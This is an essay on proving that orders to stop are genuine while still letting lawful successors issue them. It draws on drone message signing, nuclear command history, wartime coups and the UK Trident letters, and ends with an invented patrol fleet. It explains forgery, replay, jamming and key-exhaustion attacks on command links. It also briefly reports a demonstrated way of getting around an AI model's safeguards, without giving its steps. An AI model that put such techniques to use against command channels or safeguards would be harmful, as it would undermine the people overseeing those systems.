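# Authenticating orders to stop: keeping out forgeries without shutting out lawful successors

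## What an order to stop has to prove

A countermand is an order that cancels or reverses an earlier order. Governments and armed forces use countermands to recall aircraft, call off attacks and end patrols. Engineers build them into rockets and uncrewed vehicles as commands to abort, disarm or self-destruct. An enemy who forges a convincing order to stand down can take a force out of action without firing a shot. So the receiver, whether a soldier or an onboard computer, checks for proof that the order is genuine before obeying. The proof usually depends on a secret that only the proper sender should hold.

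People who hold such secrets die, lose elections, and are overthrown in coups. A successor may have the legal right to cancel an order but not the code needed to do it. Without the code, the successor's order looks the same to the receiver as an enemy's, so a recall code strong enough to keep out an enemy can also keep out the new government.

Drone software has a small version of this dilemma. PX4, an open-source autopilot, exchanges commands with its ground station in a message format called MAVLink. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* explains that an owner can load a secret key, after which the vehicle rejects nearly every message not signed with it. Changing the key takes a message signed with the current one, so an owner who has lost it cannot install another by radio. Somebody has to reach the vehicle and either delete the key file from its memory card or reload the software through a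 debug port. The developers deliberately left out a remote way to reset the key because an attacker could use it too. That seems right for a drone on a workbench, but much less so for a vessel far out at sea whose old owner will not give the key to its lawful new owner.

### Three questions inside "is this order real?"

People tend to ask whether an order is real as if that were one question. It contains three:

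1. Did the message come from the holder of the credential, and has it arrived unaltered?
2. Does that holder have lawful authority to give this order?
3. Is the order still current?

Authentication shows whether an order to stop carries a valid credential. It can help a little in determining whether the order is current, but it cannot show whether the sender has lawful authority.

In US nuclear doctrine, the legal test for who may authorise a detonation can differ greatly from the code a weapon checks. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* gives the rule that a warhead may detonate only if the President "and his lawful successors in office" have authorised it (the weapon must also sense the right physical environment, and the officer in command must clearly intend its use). But early weapons received this authorisation as a four-digit number, which cannot show who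 lawfully holds office. The people who hand out the codes therefore have to make sure that only the lawful office holder has the number, including after every death and handover.

Designers of test-ban monitoring equipment faced a version of the same problem. Their seismic sensors signed the data they sent, and *Nuclear Command and Control* recounts the worry that a government could disown an awkward reading by claiming that the official in charge of the key had defected and forged it. The designers therefore had the key generated inside the sensor after both sides had sealed it, so that no official ever held the key. This works for a sensor because it only reports data, but an order has to come from some person or office, and whoever holds the key can lose the right to use it.

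Even a genuine message from the right minister may no longer be current, because a later one may have replaced it. This matters most for a standing order, which stays in force until someone with authority cancels it. If a boat's crew has received no cancellation, either nobody has cancelled the order or the cancellation did not arrive, and the crew cannot tell which from the original order.

### Two errors and a usurper

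False acceptance means obeying a forged or unauthorised order, and false rejection means refusing a genuine and lawful one. Cryptographers have mostly worked on false acceptance. Black and Cochran (2009) describe a check that returns ACCEPT or REJECT and is meant to almost never return ACCEPT unless the real sender made the message. False rejections tend to have causes outside the mathematics, such as a lost key, a wrong clock, or a new minister who takes over an office without its codes. When the receiver refuses that minister's order, it is working as its builders intended, and an engineer testing it would record a success. Which error a designer should prefer depends on how much harm each would do.

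Neither definition fits a usurper who takes over the ministry and finds the key in the safe. He has forged nothing, and the key register may even list him as the proper holder if the staff have updated it on his instructions. He has no legal right to use the key, but an auditor who compared messages with the register would find no false acceptances. If anything, a stronger code makes this worse, because it also shuts out the lawful government trying to undo what he has done.

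### Forging, replay, jamming and coercion

ECSS (2023), the European standards body for space projects, lists masquerade, replay and jamming as separate threats in a draft security standard. They need separating because authentication protects against them to very different degrees.

Authentication exists to stop masquerade, or forging. In March 2022 a manipulated video appeared to show Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. According to DW's *The deepfakes in the disinformation war*, the message also appeared on the website of the broadcaster Ukraine 24, which soon said that hackers had put it there. The forged stop order was therefore partly delivered through a genuine channel. Hetzner and Kahn (2022) called it sloppy and reported that it fooled no one; Zelenskyy answered on Instagram almost at once. The forgery failed because it was poor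 and because the real president was free to contradict it in public. A unit cut off from the news would not have seen his reply and, had the video been better, would have had little to judge it by. Machines can be easier to fool. In March 2026 INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rated as critical a flaw in MAVLink, which does not require cryptographic authentication by default. With signing switched off, anybody who can reach the link can send any command.

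In a replay, the enemy records a genuine message and sends it again later. The recording still has a valid code, so a check on the code alone will pass it. Authentication defeats replay only if the protected message contains something that changes every time, such as a counter or the date.

Jamming blocks the signal so that the order never arrives, and no code helps against it. *Nuclear Command and Control* points out that a nuclear force's channel may be open to an attack that denies service even if nobody can manipulate it. Jamming is especially useful against a countermand, since a force that hears nothing will normally carry on with the order it already has.

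A message sent under coercion passes every technical check, because a minister with a gun to his head still sends it with the right key and the correct date. Requiring several keyholders to act together means an enemy must threaten more people, but it also means a lawful government must find more people in a hurry.

### The tools

The simplest proof is a one-time code, a secret that sender and receiver agree in advance and use for a single message. It can be a word in a sealed packet, which the receiver opens to compare with the incoming order. *Nuclear Command and Control* gives an example in which the code also carries the order. A commander and a subordinate agree that each instruction will be a number from 000 to 999, and they share a two-part secret. The first part is that even numbers mean "Attack Russia" and odd numbers mean "Attack China". The second is that a genuine number leaves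 a remainder of 12 when divided by 337. The only valid orders are therefore 12 and 686, to attack Russia, and 349, to attack China. An enemy who knows the scheme but not the secret has 1 chance in 337 of inventing a valid number. A faster computer does not improve those odds, because the secret is new each time and the enemy has nothing to compute it from.

The example shows a flaw in the scheme. An enemy who intercepts a genuine 12 can add 337 and pass on 349, which is equally valid and sends the missiles to the other country. This substitution always works. If the two possible orders were "proceed" and "recall" instead of two targets, an enemy who intercepted a single order to proceed could turn it into a valid recall. A good code therefore has to depend on the whole content of the order, so that changing the order makes the code invalid.

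An authentication tag has this property for messages of any length. The sender puts the message and a secret key through a public formula, which yields a short string, the tag, and transmits message and tag together. The receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and compares results. NIST's *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (2024), a draft from the US standards institute, specifies one widely used formula, and notes a limit that applies to all such tags: the assurance does not carry over to third parties. Whoever can check a tag can also make one. A valid tag in a boat's log would not prove to a court that the minister sent the order, because anyone else with the key could have made the tag. PX4 shares a single key among the ground station, the autopilot and any attached camera or companion computer, and the tag shows only that some device with the key sent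 the message. (MAVLink calls its tag a "signature". In the vocabulary used here it is a tag.)

With a digital signature, the sender signs an order using a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. This suits a fleet that may lose boats to the enemy. If a captured boat carries a shared key, its captors can command every other boat that uses that key, but they can't forge orders with a public key. Courts and allied forces can also check the signature. However, the signature only ties the order to a key, so a usurper who holds the private key can sign orders that pass the check.

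To deal with replay, the sender adds a counter that only goes up, and the tag or signature covers it along with the rest of the message. The receiver discards any message with a number lower than the last one it accepted. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* uses a timestamp as the counter, in units of ten microseconds since the start of 2015. A receiver should discard a signed message if its tag is wrong, if it is older than the previous message on the same stream, or if it is more than a minute behind the receiver's clock.

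Counters also have weaknesses. The receiver has to remember the latest value, but according to PX4, most operators switch a vehicle off by pulling out the battery, which usually leaves the stored time at its value from when someone last loaded a key. Until the vehicle gets the right time from another source, it can compare a recording only with that old value. Succession could also be a problem, because MAVLink's rules have a receiver move its clock forward to match any correctly signed message with a later time. Taken as written, this would let an outgoing keyholder send one message dated years ahead. The vehicle would then reject correctly dated messages as stale, even from a successor who had the key, until the successor worked out what had happened and used a still later date.

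The last item is the root key, which a device trusts from the start and uses to decide which other keys to trust. Somebody has to install it when the device has no earlier key to check it against. PX4 accepts the first key unsigned, over any link, and its developers advise loading it through a trusted connection such as a USB cable. After that, each new key must be approved using the current one. For as long as the fleet lasts, an unbroken chain of these approvals keeps out anyone without the latest key, including a lawful successor who did not receive it from the previous holder.

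### How long a code has to be

Code length is measured in bits, or binary digits, and a code of b bits has 2 to the power b possible values. If the receiver allows n attempts, an attacker who can only guess succeeds with a probability of about

n / 2^b

A 20-bit code has 1,048,576 possible values, roughly as many as six decimal digits. An attacker has about a 1 in 105,000 chance of guessing it in ten attempts, and nearly a 1 in 10 chance in 100,000 attempts. Each extra bit halves the chance. The 48-bit tag that MAVLink uses has about 281 trillion possible values, so even a million attempts would have only about a 1 in 281 million chance of success.

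Computers can handle long codes easily, but people have to read them out, copy them down and type them in. *Nuclear Command and Control* reports that American weapons laboratories found nobody could use passwords longer than twelve digits (about 40 bits) under battlefield conditions.

The formula also shows why a receiver should limit attempts. The NIST draft sets a minimum of 32 bits for shortened HMAC tags and calls for a careful risk analysis for tags under 64 bits. It also requires the designer to set a maximum number of failed checks, after which the key must be retired. In its example, a 64-bit tag and a tolerated forgery risk of 1 in 2^40 (about one in a trillion) allow 2^24 (about 16.8 million) failed checks.

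An enemy who cannot forge an order can still exploit that limit by sending invalid messages until the count runs out. The receiver then retires the key, and the rightful sender can no longer use it. This would take a long time if the limit were 16.8 million failures over a slow radio link, but only moments with a short code and a limit of ten. So a designer who shortens the code has to lower the limit to keep forgers out, and a lower limit makes it easier for an enemy to make the receiver reject genuine orders. Code length and failure limits protect only against guessing, so someone who has stolen the key succeeds at the first attempt.

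### An invented fleet

The following example is invented, and no real navy or programme stands behind it. Its facts are these:

- A minister has put 40 uncrewed patrol boats under a standing order to intercept vessels.
- Each boat listens for messages every 12 hours.
- On day 12 the minister who gave the order is removed from office.
- Three of the boats are out of contact until day 22.

Suppose first that the new minister receives the key on day 12 and sends a stop order within the hour. If nobody jams the link, 37 boats receive the order by their next listening time, at most 12 hours later. However good the codes are, the other three go on intercepting vessels for ten more days, through about twenty listening times, on the orders of someone who no longer holds office.

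Suppose the old minister keeps the key. The successor's stop order then fails the check on every boat, while the old minister's order to carry on passes on the 37 boats in contact. The check gives the same results whether the old minister has been lawfully dismissed or is the rightful minister resisting a coup.

The three silent boats remain a problem even if the successor gets the key and replaces it on the rest of the fleet. They come back on day 22 with the old key still installed, so anyone who has kept a copy can command them. An enemy might also have recorded a "continue" order that the old minister sent while they were out of reach. That order would look new to the boats because its counter is higher than the last one they accepted. MAVLink's one-minute rule would reject the recording, but it would also reject a legitimate stop order that had waited several hours at a relay station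 for a boat's next listening time. A fleet like this one would therefore need either exact timing or a looser rule.

Before the boats sail, the fleet's designers therefore have to decide who besides the minister may stop a boat and how much proof they must give, how a successor gets the keys, and what a boat should do when it has received no messages for days.

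## Deciding who may countermand when a commander dies or is removed

Designing a stop order starts with listing who may give it. The list should name offices rather than people, because a name goes out of date when that person leaves. It also has to cover cases where the office holder has died, lost the post, or been captured by the enemy, or where two people claim the office.

Governments have been careless about this even with nuclear weapons. On 4 March 1964, President Lyndon Johnson met the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, to go over his instructions for using nuclear weapons in an emergency. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, describes the notes taken by Johnson's military aide. According to the notes, if commanders could not reach the president, the vice-president would decide, or the defense secretary, Robert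 McNamara, if there was no vice-president. There was no vice-president at the time, so McNamara came next. But by law the Speaker of the House was next in line for the presidency. If Johnson had died in an attack, generals who followed the notes would have taken orders from McNamara while the law made the Speaker president.

### Orders outlive the people who give them

Military law generally keeps an order in force after the officer who issued it has gone. Under the US *Manual for Courts-Martial*, a general order remains binding when another officer takes command, until it expires by its own terms or somebody rescinds it, even if the new commander's rank is too low to have issued it. The rule is sensible because otherwise every change of command would leave a unit without general orders until the new commander issued some. But it also means that a successor who does nothing in effect renews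 orders he may never have read.

President Dwight Eisenhower's advance authorization for commanders to use nuclear weapons passed to his successor in this way. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) reports from declassified papers that Eisenhower approved instructions in late 1959 letting top commanders use nuclear weapons if an attack had killed him or left no time to ask him. According to the Archive, commanders could act without consulting the president only against military targets high in the atmosphere or at sea, such as incoming bombers. In other cases, they first had to make every effort to reach the president or his successor. If they failed, and the Soviet Union had attacked the United States itself, the head of Strategic Air Command was to order an attack on Soviet territory.

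On 19 January 1961, the day before John F. Kennedy's inauguration, Eisenhower and an aide showed him a book containing the policy, the instructions and the controls on them. The aide's record of the briefing appears in the National Security Archive's *Bill Clinton-Boris Yeltsin Discussions of the Nuclear Football* (2018). Later that month, Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him that a subordinate who faced a large Russian attack and could not reach the president could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative".

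Kennedy left the instructions in place, which the National Security Archive calls a tacit reaffirmation. In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020), a former missile launch officer, says that Kennedy gave no explicit new instructions but deliberately did not revoke the old ones. On either account, commanders went through the Berlin and Cuban missile crises with authority that a former president had given them, and Kennedy did not have to sign anything for them to keep it.

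Johnson signed an updated version in March 1964, which he understood to be basically the same as Eisenhower's. Burr found in the record of a White House meeting that, until October 1968, the instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. This applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and regardless of which of the two countries had launched it. Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended a change, and he approved it the next day, 15 October. Commanders could now make a limited response against the country that had attacked, and were to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

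Even after Johnson approved the new instructions, they could not take effect until every commander had been briefed and the Joint Chiefs had then given the order. The Pentagon's papers record a briefing on 4 November, nearly three weeks after his approval. The delay seems right, because a force split between the old order and the new could be more dangerous than one that follows the old order a little longer. But if Johnson had died in those weeks, the instructions he had just rejected would still have been in force.

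The practice took decades to end completely, and accounts differ on when it did. Knight-Boyle, in *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, finds that the last formal authority of this kind apparently ended in 1992. Blair puts the end at about 1993, based on conversations with senior generals and confirmation from William Perry, a defense secretary under President Bill Clinton. Blair adds that Clinton and Perry did not collect the launch codes that the military already held. If so, officers could still have sent an order that would pass every check, even though they no longer had permission to do so.

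### The president's card

The US president uses a card of codes, nicknamed the biscuit, to prove his identity to the Pentagon's command centre. Knight-Boyle explains that this is all the card does, although people often suppose that it launches the weapons. Once it has confirmed his identity, the command centre sends the launch crews an order with separate codes, which the crews compare with codes in their own safes.

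Kennedy had seen the need for something like this. In January 1962 his naval aide drew up questions for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, including what the president should say when he called the war room to order a strike, and how anybody there could know that the caller was the president. The National Security Archive has published the questions.

At a US presidential inauguration, authority passes to the new president at noon, and the means of proving it must pass at the same time. Usually both presidents are on the same platform. In January 2021, Donald Trump flew to Florida three hours before Joe Biden took the oath. He took the card used to authenticate his orders and was accompanied by the football, a briefcase of war plans and communications equipment. According to AFP's *Delicate dance* (2021), Biden had a second briefcase nearby and received his own card at noon, when Trump's expired.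 The NZ Herald gave the same account but added that this was how the handover should work in theory, that nobody had tried it at such a distance, and that the Pentagon had said nothing about its preparations.

The historian Garrett Graff described the switch differently to Peterson (2021) in *How Will the ‘Nuclear Football’ Handoff Go Down*, saying that Trump's authority would expire rather than his codes. Even if Trump read out the right code, Graff said, the Pentagon would no longer treat him as authorized to give the order.

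The difference matters to a designer because a former president would fail the check if the codes expire. If only the authority expires, the codes would still pass, and keeping the former president out depends on an officer who knows there is a new one. An officer in Washington can reasonably be expected to know this at noon on inauguration day, but a boat at sea has no such officer. Declassified papers confirm Eisenhower's instructions and Johnson's revision, but the account of the noon switch comes from press reports. Burr (2025) notes in a history of the football that its protocols remain highly classified.

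A successor also has to know that the arrangement exists. As vice-president, Johnson had sent back the briefcase that Kennedy's aides offered him. When Kennedy died in Dallas, the officer carrying the football took it to the hospital room where Johnson was waiting. By Burr's account, a military aide briefed Johnson on it during the flight to Washington, so he had been president for a short while before anyone explained to him how to give the order.

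### Berlin, 20 July 1944

Nobody disputed those handovers. In a coup, soldiers may receive contradictory orders from people who each claim to be in charge, and have to choose which to obey.

German officers planned to kill Adolf Hitler and then take over the state using an order that he had approved himself. Valkyrie was a plan for the Replacement Army, the troops stationed at home, to put down an uprising. Apart from Hitler, only that army's commander, General Friedrich Fromm, could set it in motion. The day went like this:

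1. Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg, Fromm's chief of staff, left a bomb at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia. It went off at about 12:40, and he flew back to Berlin believing that Hitler was dead.
2. Fromm telephoned Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, who was at the headquarters, and learned that Hitler had survived. He refused to issue the Valkyrie orders. The plotters locked him up and issued them in his name.
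3. Teleprinters carried the orders to the military districts, along with the news that Hitler was dead. Keitel sent counter-orders saying that Hitler was alive and that nobody should obey the plotters.
4. In Berlin, Major Otto Ernst Remer's guard battalion sealed off the government quarter, on orders from the city's commandant. Remer then went to see Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister.
5. Goebbels rang Hitler's headquarters and handed over the telephone. Hitler asked Remer whether he recognised his voice. Remer had met him when receiving a decoration, and said that he did. Hitler told him to crush the revolt, and by about midnight it was over.

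The district commanders could check that the Valkyrie orders had come over an official line, from the right headquarters, under the name of a general entitled to give them. The orders passed all these checks because the plotters worked at that headquarters, so better codes would not have exposed them. Keitel's counter-orders also came over official lines. The commanders needed to know whether Hitler was alive, and they could not learn that by checking the messages. German soldiers had sworn their oath to Hitler personally, so his death would have mattered far more to them than an ordinary change of command.

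The plotters failed because Hitler survived and they had not cut the telephones. If the bomb had killed him, Remer could not have spoken to him, and the same orders might well have succeeded. A voice on the telephone would also be weaker proof of identity now than in 1944, when nobody could fake one convincingly.

### Tokyo, 14–15 August 1945

On the night of 14 August, Emperor Hirohito recorded a broadcast announcing Japan's surrender. A group of army officers led by Major Kenji Hatanaka set out to stop it. They needed the Imperial Guards division, which protected the palace, but its commander, Lieutenant General Takeshi Mori, would not join them, so Hatanaka shot him. The plotters then wrote a division order telling the guards to occupy the palace and cut it off from the outside, and stamped it with Mori's own seal.

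The guards obeyed. The seal was genuine, and the order read like a real one because the plotters included an officer from the division's staff. Nobody could confirm it with Mori because he was dead. The plotters had also told the colonel commanding the troops at the palace that the army's leaders were behind them, but he began to have doubts as the night wore on and no senior general appeared.

Around dawn, General Shizuichi Tanaka arrived in person. He commanded the army responsible for the Tokyo region, so he was Mori's superior. He told the guards' officers that Mori was dead and the order was false, and sent the troops back to their posts. The troops obeyed, and the broadcast took place at noon.

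The officers accepted Tanaka's authority without a code or seal because they knew who he was and that he outranked the man whose seal was on the order. This was a very good way to cancel a forged order, but it depended on the general being a short drive away. It would not have worked for the Japanese soldiers still at war on remote islands, and it would not work for a computer, which cannot rely on knowing a general personally.

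### Seoul, December 2024

When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea late on 3 December 2024, it was clear that he had given the order and that he held the office. A military decree banned the National Assembly's activities, and soldiers entered its building. At about one the next morning, all 190 members present in the chamber, out of 300 in total, voted to end martial law.

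Under the constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of all members asks him to, but only he can lift it. The speaker announced that martial law was now void, while the military reportedly said it would stay in force until the president lifted it. Soldiers began to leave the building after the vote, but Yoon wanted to keep the order and did not announce that he was withdrawing it until about half past four, more than three hours after the vote.

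A rule that lets one body demand a cancellation should therefore specify whether the demand itself cancels the order. If the demand does not, the designer needs to decide what happens if the issuer refuses.

The issuer might also comply and then give the order again. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous activities, describes one such case. The US Department of the Interior suspended deepwater drilling in 2010 after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, and a court blocked the suspension. The department withdrew it and issued a second one to the same effect. The trial judge treated this as contempt, but an appeals court disagreed because the injunction covered only the order it named. A countermand to a fleet should therefore state whether it cancels a single order or also suspends the power to issue another.

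### When two people claim the office

A government can prepare for a disputed succession in several ways.

**A named line of succession** sets out in advance who takes over from whom. It is fast, everybody can learn it beforehand, and engineers can load the successors' keys before a boat sails. It works well when the office holder has plainly died, and it can also handle capture if a rule suspends a captured minister's authority until release. But it helps only once people agree that the post is empty. If a minister says that his dismissal was illegal, the line shows who would replace him but doesn't settle whether he should be replaced. The people on it may also work in the same building, where one attack could reach them all.

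**A quorum across institutions** needs several keyholders who do not answer to one another, such as a parliament's speaker, a senior judge and a military chief, so that a usurper has to win over or coerce more than one of them. US law has a similar arrangement for removing a president's powers. In January 2021, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi publicly sought assurances from the country's top general about Trump's access to nuclear codes, but the general made no commitment. The NZ Herald explained that taking Trump out of the chain of command would have been illegal unless the cabinet had declared him unfit or the Senate had convicted him.

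The drawback is that a quorum is easier to block. When an order needs k of n keyholders, an enemy must control k of them to forge one but silence only n − k + 1 to prevent a genuine one. If all three keyholders must agree, silencing one is enough. If two of three must agree, the enemy needs two people for either purpose, which is why two of three is a common compromise. The members also have to find one another in a crisis. In Seoul, lawmakers had to get past police and soldiers to vote.

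**An outside body** can decide whose signature counts. After Ivory Coast's presidential election in November 2010, the electoral commission declared Alassane Ouattara the winner, but the Constitutional Council named the sitting president, Laurent Gbagbo. Gbagbo kept control of the ministries, but the state's accounts were at the Central Bank of West African States, which Ivory Coast shares with seven other countries. On 23 December, ministers from the member states decided that only people appointed by Ouattara's government could sign for the accounts, so the signatures of Gbagbo's officials were no longer supposed to release money.

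This avoids the greatest difficulty in a disputed succession, because the new signatory needs nothing from the old one. But the decision came almost four weeks after the vote, and the bank's governor, an ally of Gbagbo, was accused of letting him go on drawing money. The region's heads of state forced the governor out in January. Gbagbo's government then seized the bank's offices in Abidjan, and he lost power only in April, after fighting. A government might accept such outside judgement over its bank accounts, but few seem likely to accept it over their armed boats.

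Whichever of these a government picks, the boat's computer cannot judge who lawfully holds command. It can check whether a signature matches a key and whether two valid signatures have arrived. To settle the Ivorian dispute, it would have had to weigh the ballots, the constitution and the powers of two rival institutions. A programmer who wants a boat to obey "the lawful minister" always has to translate that phrase into a list of keys, so the constitutional question becomes who may change the list.

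People who have only a code to judge by are in much the same position. Blair recalls that missile crews like his would not have known whether a valid launch order came from the president or an unauthorised source. The colonel at the palace in Tokyo had more to go on, because he could wonder why no general had turned up.

### Who may stop an AI service

For commercial AI systems, the law has often not settled who may give the stop order. Perez surveyed 40 instruments of AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None of them fully sets out how to coordinate a stop or when the system may start again. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or something similar, and that businesses using such systems suspend them in some circumstances. It does not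 specify who may order a suspension, or on what evidence.

Perez also examined some 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI in a public database. Two language models from different laboratories coded each incident separately, under a protocol fixed in advance. In about 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where somebody could have done so, the models identified what was missing. For harms such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, it was mostly legal authority. Someone had a practical way to intervene, but nobody had a clear right to use it. For vehicles, robots and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), it was mostly the technical means.

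These figures are rough. A database of harms will tend to miss systems that somebody stopped before they did any damage, which probably inflates the 80 percent. Two models can also agree and both be wrong, especially about whether somebody could have stopped a system when nobody did, and the split between legal and technical gaps depends on such judgements. Still, a fraud victim could plausibly know what needs to stop and have no power to stop it.

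A dispute in June 2026 centred on the same gap. On 9 June the AI company Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5. It gave a version with some safeguards lifted, Claude Mythos 5, only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and infrastructure. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

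The government cited national security and a demonstrated method of getting around the models' safeguards. It could argue that a model this good at finding software vulnerabilities might do serious harm before a slower procedure was finished. But it disclosed no specific finding and has not published the directive or stated its legal basis, so much of what is known about the order comes from Anthropic's statement. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a statutory process "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

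Neither side claimed that the order was a forgery. They disagreed about the government's grounds and the process it should have followed, and authentication could not resolve either question. Perez finds that an executive order signed a week earlier does not specify who may halt a model already in use. Access returned in stages, ending with a worldwide release on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated method. Anthropic had a point about process, because a company cannot easily contest a finding it has not seen. The government's case for speed is harder to judge while its evidence stays secret.

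### The list for the example fleet

The 40 patrol boats need a list that works on day 12, when the minister loses office. A reasonable one would be:

1. **The minister in office** may stop any or all of the boats, and is the only person who may order them to resume.
2. **The deputy minister, and then the prime minister,** may stop the boats if the minister is dead, captured, or out of reach for 12 hours.
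3. **The duty commander** may stop a single boat for safety reasons, and must tell the minister at once.
4. **Any two of the speaker of parliament, the chief justice and the chief of the defence staff** may stop the whole fleet if two people claim to be minister. The boats then stay stopped until two of these three have confirmed who the minister is.
5. **Anyone alongside a boat** may stop it with a switch on the hull.

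An enemy who is already alongside can disable a boat in plenty of other ways, so the switch is less reckless than it may look. A fishing crew about to be run down also has no time to reach a minister. Railways took a similar view long ago. Perez quotes a London rule book of 1898 under which drivers, guards and even gatekeepers carried small explosive charges to lay on the rails as a signal to stop.

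The list leaves out foreign bodies, since the Ivorian decision took weeks and crews on these boats listen for messages every 12 hours. Everyone on the list is briefed when they take office, so nobody has to learn the procedure during a crisis, as Johnson had to. A new minister must also confirm or cancel the standing order in writing within 48 hours. The order stays in force meanwhile, but the minister cannot renew it by doing nothing.

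If the dismissal on day 12 is lawful and uncontested, the new minister can cancel the order that afternoon, and the 37 boats in contact stop within 12 hours. If the old minister refuses to go, two of the three keyholders can stop those boats while the courts decide, so neither claimant can use them. In either case, the three silent boats carry on until day 22.

If the chief of the defence staff led a coup, he would still need the speaker's or the chief justice's signature to get the boats moving again. The list cannot prevent him from threatening one of them. He could also stop the fleet, leaving the coast unpatrolled, if one of them agreed that the ministry was in dispute. For patrol boats, that is probably an acceptable risk in return for keeping them out of a coup. A government facing an invasion might decide differently and require all three signatures to stop the fleet this way.

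## Replacing Britain's letters of last resort when the prime minister changes

Each new British prime minister writes new nuclear instructions by hand, whereas Kennedy kept Eisenhower's in force by not revoking them. The British instructions, called the letters of last resort, are four identical letters telling the captains of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines what to do if a nuclear attack has wiped out the government. A new prime minister's letters replace the old ones, which officials destroy unread. Frayer (2026), in *Andy Burnham becomes U.K. prime minister*, reported the latest change of prime minister, from Keir Starmer to Andy Burnham on 20 July 2026.

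At least one of the submarines is always on patrol, and its crew tries hard to stay hidden, so nobody can replace the letter on board on the day the prime minister changes.

### From the briefing to the safe

Officials brief a new prime minister within hours of taking office. McKeon (2024), in *'Grim briefings' on nuclear option await Starmer on first day as PM*, says the briefing takes place in a secure room. The head of the armed forces and the cabinet secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, explain what the country's weapons are and how much damage one Trident missile can do. The prime minister then gets paper and envelopes and writes the letters alone. A senior submarine officer quoted in Forces News' *'Letter Of Last Resort' Will Be One Of Boris Johnson's First Tasks* says there is also a shredder for destroying any drafts.

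Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026), an Italian news report on Burnham's letters, gives a slightly different account, in which military officers bring several draft letters that the prime minister may use or ignore. The prime minister also need not write the letters immediately. Robin Butler, the cabinet secretary who briefed John Major and Tony Blair, told McKeon's news agency that both took time to think before deciding.

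A courier takes the sealed envelopes to the submarine base at Faslane in Scotland, where they go into a safe inside another safe in each submarine's control room. The officer quoted by Forces News said that the old letters go into a shredder, while Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, reported that officials burn them. Pashby (2026), in *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*, quotes a 2015 statement from the Ministry of Defence that it keeps the letters only until a later version replaces them.

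### When a captain may open the letter

A captain needs the letter only if orders have stopped coming by the normal route. On that route, the prime minister authenticates a firing message, staff encode and transmit it, and two officers on the submarine other than the captain check it. This description comes from *United Kingdom* (Gower 2019), by a retired rear admiral who was responsible for nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence.

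In the 1980s, when the submarines carried the older Polaris missile, each submarine's safe held two envelopes. Thin Pinstriped Line's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2024), a post on a defence blog, quotes a declassified brief that officials prepared for an incoming prime minister. If there were signs of a nuclear attack on Britain, or if all naval broadcasts had been silent for four hours, the captain was to open an envelope from the Commander-in-Chief Fleet, the admiral in charge of the navy's operations. The instructions inside set out the circumstances in which he could open the other envelope, which was from the prime minister.

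The admiral decided how a captain should establish that the government had gone, and the prime minister decided what the captain should do next. This division was sensible because, in principle, the navy could change the admiral's conditions when its radio equipment changed, without anyone having to see or rewrite the prime minister's order. Accounts of the present Trident submarines do not mention a letter from the admiral.

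Gower says only that a captain must now complete a complex, many-step process that takes considerable time. The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* describes crews trying to pick up military transmitters and BBC Radio 4 for a period rumoured to be a few days. In June 2026, the BBC stopped broadcasting Radio 4 on long wave, the signal that submarines could receive. Il Post reports that crews now rely on other means, including satellite signals, but gives no source.

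Silence is weak evidence that a government has been destroyed, because jamming or a broken transmitter can also cause it. Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse* mentions reports that submarines went briefly on alert in 2004, when a power cut took Radio 4 off the air for 15 minutes. An enemy could also imitate British broadcasts so that a captain kept the envelope shut. Slow and varied checks make a captain less likely to open the envelope wrongly or to leave it shut wrongly. The captain has time for them because an enemy would struggle to find the submarine.

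### The options, as reported

The government has never published the options. The historian Peter Hennessy, whose work is the main public source on the letters, says that there are typically four, according to McKeon:

- retaliate
- do not retaliate
- put the submarine under the command of an ally, usually the United States or Australia
- let the captain decide

Hennessy's earlier list, quoted by Arms Control Wonk, was different. A "veteran nuclear planner" had told him that the letter could instruct a captain to join the Americans, go to Australia, destroy Moscow (or the capital of whichever country had attacked), or use his own judgement. The list did not include the option of not retaliating, but this may not have restricted prime ministers, since Il Post reports that they can write a letter from scratch.

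Officials have not confirmed whether the four options reported in the press are correct. In July 2026 the Ministry of Defence told Pashby's publication that it held no documents showing whether they were, and suggested asking the Cabinet Office, which administers the letters. The options are plausible, but the evidence for them comes largely from Hennessy and the people who spoke to him.

### A submarine already on patrol

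McKeon reports that the previous prime minister's instructions stay in force until the new letters are delivered. In 1997, one submarine put to sea just before Blair took office. Hennessy said Blair was "quite exercised" to find that Major's letter would be on board for nearly three months.

Such delays are probably normal. Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026), a post on a naval history blog, puts the length of patrols in 2022 at about 130 days. If a prime minister takes office at a random point in a patrol of that length, the predecessor's letter will stay at sea for another 65 days on average. If patrols are still that long, a submarine that sailed just before Burnham took office could carry Starmer's letter until late November 2026.

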